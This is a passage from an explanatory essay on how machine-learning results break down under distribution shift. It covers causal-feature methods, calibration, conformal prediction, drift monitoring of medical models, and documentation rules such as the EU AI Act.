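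Zhang and colleagues compared eight methods, including ordinary training, on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. None of the others consistently beat ordinary training on the X-rays. Some did slightly better on the intensive-care records, but only after the researchers added a strong spurious correlation that reversed in the test data.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the underlying idea more directly on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural shift between groups of people or places. For each task, they divided the features by their causal relation to the outcome. For a diabetes diagnosis, for example, they counted education and former smoking as causes, obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also lead to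 weight gain, and high blood pressure as a consequence. They then trained more than 40,000 models across these sets of features.

Models with all the features had the best accuracy in the target in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. The causal models didn't lose less accuracy between source and target, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more. Five tasks had features that were consequences of the outcome, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the target every time, although in theory such features should be avoided. IRM and similar methods could be used in eight tasks, and they never did better than ordinary training with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks.

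The causal sets were often very small. The set for predicting deaths in hospital contained 5 of 7,491 features, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. With so little information, they were bound to do worse than models using the larger set in the source. More surprisingly, the larger set kept its advantage after the shift, and this is the part of the result that counts against relying on causes.

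In theory, causal methods have the smallest worst-case error when features can change by any amount and all direct causes are known. Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted this, but they doubt that ordinary tables of data meet these conditions. They also note that causal relations themselves vary. For example, smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. They name predicting pneumonia deaths outside the hospital as one task where causal methods might still help.

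### Were those features causal?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, defend the theory by examining which features had been stable. Many of those labelled causal had the largest changes in their relation to the outcome, including race and place of birth in the income task. Many non-causal features had changed little or not at all, so a model that used all the features had more stable information. They conclude that the study does not test whether causal mechanisms generalise, because either the labels were wrong or unrecorded factors affected both the features and the outcome.

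The pneumonia data support the point about unrecorded factors. Asthma is plausibly a cause of death from pneumonia, but its effect is unstable in a model that omits treatment, another cause of the outcome. The theory guarantees stable effects only when a model includes every cause, and few datasets record them all.

Machlanski and colleagues also construct data in which causal features give better predictions in the target. The outcome is the sum of a causal part, a part predicted by other features, and random noise, and the second part changes sign in the target. Suppose the second part and the noise each have a variance of 1. A model with only the causal feature has a mean squared error of 2 in both settings, while a model with all the features has an error of 1 in the source and 5 in the target. This confirms the logic, though the example was built to produce that result. Even then, the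 model with all the features has the lower average error if fewer than a quarter of future cases come from the reversed setting.

The reply preserves the theory but makes it less useful. If experts who consult the medical and social research cannot tell which features will be stable, the advice to use stable features is correct but hard to follow.

A newer explanation accounts for why non-causal features help. Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, a presentation of research for a 2026 conference, blame hidden factors that influence both inputs and outcome and whose frequency differs between settings. Suppose poverty affects health but is not in the data. A region with more poverty will then have worse outcomes for the same recorded findings, which is a concept shift. If the model also receives the type of housing, which reveals something about poverty, part of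 the difference between regions becomes a difference in inputs. The concept shift shrinks and the covariate shift grows, which is usually a good exchange for a flexible model. The presentation gives these accuracies in the target, using the same three kinds of feature set:

| Training method | Causal features | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
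| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For the first two methods, nearly all the benefit comes from adding the arguably causal features. The remaining features make little difference, so the table is better evidence against using very few features than for using all of them. IRM does the worst of the methods with every feature set.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that ordinary training does so well on popular benchmarks because they lack the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that an average over all target cases can hide groups for which models that score better in the source do not score better in the target. Both criticisms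 are fair, but a search for badly served groups will usually find some. Such a group matters most if a developer could have recognised it beforehand, as a doctor could have recognised patients with asthma.

The record of the special methods has not changed much since. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust, 2026) still describes them as failing to outperform ordinary training consistently, partly because their assumptions do not match real shifts. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports large gains for its own method on benchmarks with spurious correlations: 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on the face images of CelebA, but only 6.6% on Colored MNIST. Most of the older methods in the comparison did poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. The new method also uses a small number of unlabelled target cases, so it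 does not have to infer what will change from the sources alone.

### A few labels from the target

Labelled cases from the target are more informative still. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines how many are needed to benefit from partial causal knowledge. In one example, a skin cancer model is moved to a population with different skin tones. One candidate model uses only the causes of the disease, while another also uses a symptom that may appear differently in the two populations. Both can learn from plentiful source data, and the few target cases serve only to choose between them.

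If the candidates' errors in the target differ by Δ, the number of labelled target cases needed is proportional to 1/Δ. Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that this many are enough, given sufficient source data and a limited shift in the inputs, and that no method can reliably succeed with fewer. Simply choosing the candidate with the lower error on the target sample may require a number proportional to 1/Δ². For a Δ of 0.01, ignoring constants, that means 10,000 cases instead of 100.

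Causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large, because the candidates then differ enough that a few cases can show which is better. When the shift is small, it may be impossible to tell which is better, but choosing the wrong one does little harm. This fits the benchmark results, in which most natural shifts were apparently too mild for causal features to help.

A random sample from the target can replace the assumptions about stability if the aim is to estimate a quantity rather than build a better model. Suppose a language model classifies 30% of 100,000 posts as being about inflation. Researchers label 200 of the posts at random and find that 50 are about inflation, while the model flagged 62 of the 200. The model's share is 6 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 24%. If the model misclassified 20 of the 200 posts, the standard error of the corrected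 estimate is about 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 for an estimate from the 200 labels alone.

Dell and Rambachan emphasise that this correction works however biased the model is. A poor model makes the estimate less precise but not systematically wrong. For a yes-or-no question and a reasonably accurate model, they think a couple of hundred labels are often enough. The correction still requires correct labels and a random sample, but people can check both more easily than they can check whether smoke looks the same from space in two regions. The 200 posts represent only the collection they came from, so using the same correction on next year's posts would again require assuming that the model's errors have not changed.

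## Recognising when a result no longer applies

Labelling 200 new posts every year would show whether the model's errors have changed. Many users cannot run a similar check, because outcomes take months to appear or cost too much to collect. Without those outcomes, they have to rely on the new inputs, the model's output for them, and whatever its makers wrote about its limits.

### Distance from the training data

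Chemists build models that predict a molecule's activity, such as its toxicity to fish, from its structure. A model's applicability domain is the range of molecules for which it is reliable. Guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires a clearly defined applicability domain before a model counts as valid for regulatory use, but there is no single accepted way to compute one.

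A common choice for linear models is leverage, which measures how far a molecule lies from the centre of the training data. With one feature x and n training molecules, it is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Chemists often set the limit at three times the average leverage, or 6/n for a straight line fitted to n molecules. Suppose the feature is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, and 50 training molecules have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 on this scale. The limit is then 0.12. A molecule at 4 has a leverage of 0.10 and lies inside the domain, while one at 5 has a leverage of 0.20 and lies outside.

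Leverage is calculated only from the inputs, so it cannot detect a change in how they relate to the outcome. If a laboratory starts exposing the fish for four days instead of two, more molecules will count as toxic, but every molecule's leverage will stay the same.

The choice of distance measure also matters. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether immune receptors bind to a target such as a viral fragment. An earlier benchmark had found almost no correlation between performance and a simple count of differences from the training sequences. Zheng and colleagues instead combined the distances for all the protein chains and gave more weight to the informative ones. For T cell receptors, the correlation between this distance and performance averaged 0.87 in strength, compared with 0.43 when they used a single chain.

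They fitted a curve to this decline and used it to predict how well models would perform on new datasets. The average error was between 0.008 and 0.070, depending on the type of receptor and test. These predictions can help a laboratory decide whether an experiment is worth its cost. But fitting the curve requires known outcomes at various distances, so the curve is itself learned from data. Zheng and colleagues point out that the rules of binding can differ for a new target. The curve can allow for how much they usually differ, but not for a target at a familiar distance whose rules differ more than usual.

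### Confidence far from the data

Many models give a probability with each prediction. In a simple classifier, this probability reflects the input's distance from the boundary between two answers, not from the training data, so it may not warn that an input is unlike that data. In the invented blood test used earlier, source readings ran from 0 to 10 and patients above 5 were sick. A logistic regression with s = x − 5 gives a reading of 10 a 99.3% probability of sickness. In the target, readings ran from 20 to 30 and patients above 25 were healthy. For a reading of 28, the model gives a probability of being healthy of about one in ten billion, although every such patient is healthy.

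*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on increasingly distorted images, as well as on text and other data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the test data moved further from the training data, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. One popular correction rescales a model's outputs until its probabilities match the frequencies observed on data like the training data. It worked well on such data but fell behind other methods under strong shifts. Averaging several separately trained networks generally worked best, though its accuracy and calibration still declined.

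For language models, a common measure is perplexity, which is low when a model gave high probability to the correct words. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that chooses between two answers with constant confidence c and accuracy a. The logarithm of its perplexity is

−a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c).

Two invented models show what a shift can do.

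| Model | Confidence | Accuracy in source | Perplexity in source | Accuracy in target | Perplexity in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 80% | 1.65 | 70% | 1.89 |
| Confident | 99% | 90% | 1.60 | 80% | 2.53 |

Suppose one model is 99% confident and 90% accurate, and another is 80% confident and 80% accurate. The data then changes, and both lose ten percentage points of accuracy while their confidence stays the same. The confident model is still more accurate, but a developer choosing by perplexity would now switch to the cautious one. Veličković and colleagues tracked a language model as it learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and found that distribution shifts were a key reason why perplexity favoured less accurate versions. Someone who acts on the probabilities may still be better off with the cautious model, because its confidence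 is closer to its accuracy.

Perplexity can also be low when an answer is wrong. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a language model of a common type can confidently copy one endlessly long string of bits, there are other strings that it copies wrongly with almost no effect on perplexity. Perplexity is averaged over the whole string, so one wrong bit barely changes it. A model that gives the correct value of the last of 1,000 bits a probability of 1%, and is nearly certain of the others, has a perplexity of about 1.005, where 1 is perfect. One wrong date in a long passage would have just as little effect.

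Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag inputs that are unlike the training data. A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and accepts the input if the score is at least some threshold λ. The simplest detectors use the model's highest class probability as the score. Others measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. Researchers widely assumed that a more accurate classifier would also improve detection.

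Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested whether more accurate networks are better at detecting unfamiliar images. They took 56 networks of the same design, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, combined each with 21 detectors, and tested them on eight collections of unfamiliar images. Up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate networks tended to be better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08.

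A correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, so it is safer to conclude that accuracy above the standard level hardly predicts detection. Some detectors got much worse with the most accurate networks, while others hardly changed. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that some modern training methods, such as blending pairs of images, squeeze the network's internal features together, so the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

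The unfamiliar images all came from classes that ImageNet does not contain. A detector that recognises such images could help a food-sorting machine detect a foreign object, but it would not detect a change in the relation between a familiar input and its outcome. As with sepsis alarms, the share of its warnings that are correct also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which nobody knows before deployment.

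### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a model's performance on labelled cases to produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. It does not rely on the model's stated confidence being correct. If a hospital wants the set to include the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, the permitted error rate α is 10%.

1. Run the finished model on n labelled calibration cases that played no part in training. For each case, compute the score sᵢ = 1 − p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
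2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Let q be the score in position (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th score.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis y for which 1 − p(y | x) is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a patient a 55% probability of pneumonia, 35% of heart failure and 10% of a blood clot, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

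If C(X) is the set for a new patient with findings X and diagnosis Y, the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Conformal prediction's 90% coverage guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Cases that satisfy the i.i.d. assumption are exchangeable. Ignoring ties, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a joint ranking with the 99 calibration scores. The prediction set misses the true diagnosis only if this score is in one of the ten highest places, which has a probability of 10%. This holds for any model, however bad, but a bad model tends to produce larger sets.

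The 90% coverage is an average over all patients. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients in group A and 45% in group B. If 90% of patients belong to A, overall coverage is 90%. If A's share then falls to 40%, coverage falls to 0.4 · 95% + 0.6 · 45% = 65%, and the size of the sets does not reliably indicate the drop.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) how importance weights can restore the guarantee. Each calibration score gets the weight w(xᵢ), and the new patient counts as one more case, with weight w(x) and an infinitely high score. The cutoff q is the lowest score such that cases scoring at or below it have at least 90% of the total weight. With equal weights, this is the ordinary method.

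If the source has too few relevant cases, the weighted method produces very large sets. Suppose group B makes up 1% of source patients and 60% of target patients, so each patient in B gets a weight of 60 and each patient in A about 0.4. With 98 calibration patients from A and one from B, a new patient from B has about 38% of the total weight. The calibration patients have only the other 62%, which is less than the required 90%, so the set has to include every possible diagnosis. Such a set doesn't help a doctor, but it accurately reflects how little can be learned from one patient in B.

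The restored guarantee is exact only if the weights are correct and P(Y | X) is the same in source and target. A hospital cannot detect a change in P(Y | X) from the weights, but it can once it knows patients' outcomes. Among 200 patients, it should expect about 20 whose prediction sets omit the true outcome, and 45 would be hard to explain by chance.

### The cost of not answering

A set of ten possible diagnoses is little more useful than no answer. A system can also abstain, returning no prediction and leaving the case to a person. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and its developers let it abstain on the 300 where it is least confident. If it is wrong on 28 of the remaining 700, its error rate on the cases it answers falls from 10% to 4%.

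The other 72 errors were among the 300 cases that now go to doctors, so these cases are harder than average. If the doctors get 10% of them wrong, there will be 58 errors in total, 30 from the doctors and 28 from the model. The doctors will also need 50 hours to review these cases, at ten minutes each. The model's 4% error rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the 30% of cases it did not answer.

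If an error is 50 times as bad as having a doctor review the case, and the review would settle the case, the model should answer only when its chance of error is below 2%. But this rule needs a correct estimate of that chance, and a shift in the data can make the estimate wrong. For example, the blood-test model would always answer on a reading of 28, even if a shift had made its estimate wrong.

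A model that often abstains can still be unreliable when it does answer. In Nicolaysen's test on Norwegian law, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable answer to 93% of the questions, and only about 7% of its usable answers were correct.

### Monitoring medical models

Operators can compare each month's inputs with the training data as soon as the inputs arrive, but a difference is not necessarily harmful. In the earlier example of a model that errs on 5% of group A and 30% of group B, a larger share of A would count as drift but would lower the overall error. Operators can check directly whether the result still holds by measuring the error, but only once outcomes are known, which can take months for loan defaults.

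Regulators have a similar difficulty with medical devices. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised over 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026. The FDA's database of adverse events does not record a gradual loss of accuracy, because this is not a reportable event. Makers usually lock a model once it is approved, but they can make later changes without a new submission if the FDA has approved a plan describing them.

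AEGIS, developed at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, turns such a plan into fixed rules. Each time developers retrain a model, AEGIS issues one of four decisions about the new version. A separate alarm covers the version already in use. In a test on sepsis prediction, the rules included the following:

| Output | Main trigger |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below a fixed reference |
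| Conditional approval | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Approve | The new version passes the checks |
| Alarm about the version in use | Drift score above 0.90, among other triggers |

Separating the alarm about the old version of a model from the decision on the new one is useful because one version can be safe to use when the other isn't. When the researchers drastically rescaled the features of 100 patients, AEGIS approved the new version but raised an alarm about the old one. When they corrupted a batch of 25,000 records, the new version's sensitivity fell to 0.43. AEGIS rejected it and raised an alarm about the old version too, so a hospital would have had no model it could safely use. The researchers designed these changes to trigger particular decisions, so the results show that the rules work as intended but don't show whether they catch real problems.

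A more realistic test was whether the drift score could distinguish one hospital's patients from another's. The score compares each of 34 features separately with its values in the reference data.

| Patients per batch | AUROC for telling the hospitals apart | Batches from the other hospital with a drift score above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% |

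The drift score gave no false alarms at any batch size. With 100 patients per batch, it was higher for every batch from the other hospital than for any from the first, but none reached the threshold. An intensive care unit with 20 new patients a week would need about six months to collect 500. A lower threshold would trigger alarms sooner, but a comparison of only two hospitals gives little basis for choosing one elsewhere.

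Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that the drift score detects only changes in the inputs and leave concept shift for future work. Because the score tests each feature separately, it also misses changes in how features occur together. If fever and a fast pulse are as common as before but no longer occur in the same patients, the score does not change. AEGIS can detect some concept shifts through lower accuracy, but this requires new cases with correct labels.

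If a hospital's patients have changed permanently, a fixed test set can also lead it to reject a model that suits them better. In a second experiment, on outlining brain tumours in scans, AEGIS approved a version that scored 0.742 on the fixed set (1 would be a perfect match with the experts' outlines). It then rejected the next five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723. Four of those scored 0.90 or higher on newly arriving scans, compared with 0.89 for the approved version, though these scores are not strictly comparable because the new scans differed from round to round.

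Monitoring also requires someone with the authority to act on it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI, a nonprofit organisation, is looking for American hospitals to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices after deployment. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, advised buyers to agree on how they will notice when a device fails and who has the authority to switch it off.

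### A different population or a broken pipeline

The same drift in a model's inputs can have different causes that need different responses. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel, in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). If the records show more customers with no listening activity, people may really be listening less, or the software that combines the customer list with the listening records may have failed for some customers and entered zeros.

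Suppose 20 of 100 customers are inactive, and 30% of inactive customers and 5% of active customers cancel, so the expected number of cancellations is ten. If 30 more customers become inactive, the expected number rises to 17.5. If the software wrongly records 30 active customers as inactive, the expected number stays at ten. The data show 50 inactive customers in both cases, but the records need correcting only in the second.

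Methods that estimate a model's performance without new outcomes usually assume a single cause for any change in it. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of customers has changed. Optimal transport matches new records with labelled old ones and assumes that the outcomes are unaffected. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each method's estimate was from the model's actual F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cancellations caught.

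| What changed | No adjustment | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to combine | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A method that assumed the wrong cause did worse than no adjustment. When both causes were present, so did both methods.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce each change on older data whose outcomes are known. If ages are now missing for 60% of customers, they delete ages at that rate from the older records and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then weight the older customers to match the current mix, using only features that the fault did not affect, and run the model. Its score estimates current performance. Rerunning the test without one of the faults estimates how much repairing that fault would help.

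Across several datasets and types of fault, reproducing both changes generally gave the most accurate estimates. With missing data at the music service, its average error in the estimated F1 score was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for no adjustment. It was not always best, however. For example, with missing data in a set of loans, making no adjustment gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

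A simulation of twelve weeks at the music service shows why repair estimates are useful, since a monitor that ranked faults by size could have sent engineers to the wrong one. Outcomes arrived only after 37 days. In week 6, many customer profiles were missing, but restoring them would have helped little, while correcting a changed list of payment types would have helped most. In week 12, updating old activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

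The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled. The simulated faults did not cause this fall, and Leest and colleagues do not know what did. Weighting can reproduce a different mix of customers, but not a change in how similar customers behave. The experiments also favoured the method, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main tests, assumed engineers had identified all of them. Estimates were less accurate when some faults were unidentified.

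### Putting the limits in writing

A maker can also state a model's limits before anyone uses it. According to ICT&health's *AI is geen IT. Aandachtspunten bij de implementatie van AI*, a hospital can ask for a model card, which describes a system's intended use, performance, limitations, risks, and training and validation data. The OECD recommends updating the card when the model changes or results from real use become available.

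Public records often lack basic information about a product. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, describes a 2026 study of 1,546 entries for medical software in the European database EUDAMED. The researchers found documented AI functions in 386 products, but only 28 of these could be identified as using AI from the database alone.

The European Union's AI Act in effect requires makers of high-risk systems to state some of the conditions under which a result holds, along with the result itself. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. They must also give the accuracy users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must report performance for particular groups.

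Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to follow the instructions and monitor how it operates. A hospital that used a model outside its stated purpose could therefore break the law even if it worked well there. Makers must also collect and analyse performance data after a system goes on sale.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, which entered into force that month, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

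In the United States, a hospital may have to do this checking itself. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that the Epic Sepsis Model did not go through FDA clearance because it was deployed as decision-support software, which left oversight to hospitals.

Mukundan and colleagues argue that, beyond a stated purpose and accuracy, regulation should require evidence that the output measures what people take it to measure, that the data support the claimed relation, and that the relation holds for the people and setting in question. For example, a model may accurately predict how long employees stay in a job. If an employer takes a short predicted stay as a sign of low diligence, the model's accuracy does not justify that conclusion, since people also leave because of poor working conditions or better offers.

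They propose a document called a Validity Case, written for each claim that an organisation relies on. It states the claim, the evidence, the assumptions and the permitted uses. It also requires the organisation to narrow the use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions already made if the justification fails. The last option would matter most to someone such as a rejected job applicant, who gains nothing from a correction that applies only to future applicants.

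The AI Act already covers some of this, including assumptions about what the data measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends documenting assumptions and responding when people use a system outside the conditions it was validated for, but its guidance is voluntary. The main addition is to tie the evidence to a specific claim and to say in advance what will happen if the evidence proves inadequate.

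A Validity Case would have helped only partly with the pneumonia models. It could have ruled out using them to send people home until someone had evidence about home treatment, but it could not have listed patients with asthma as a group at special risk before anyone had noticed the pattern.
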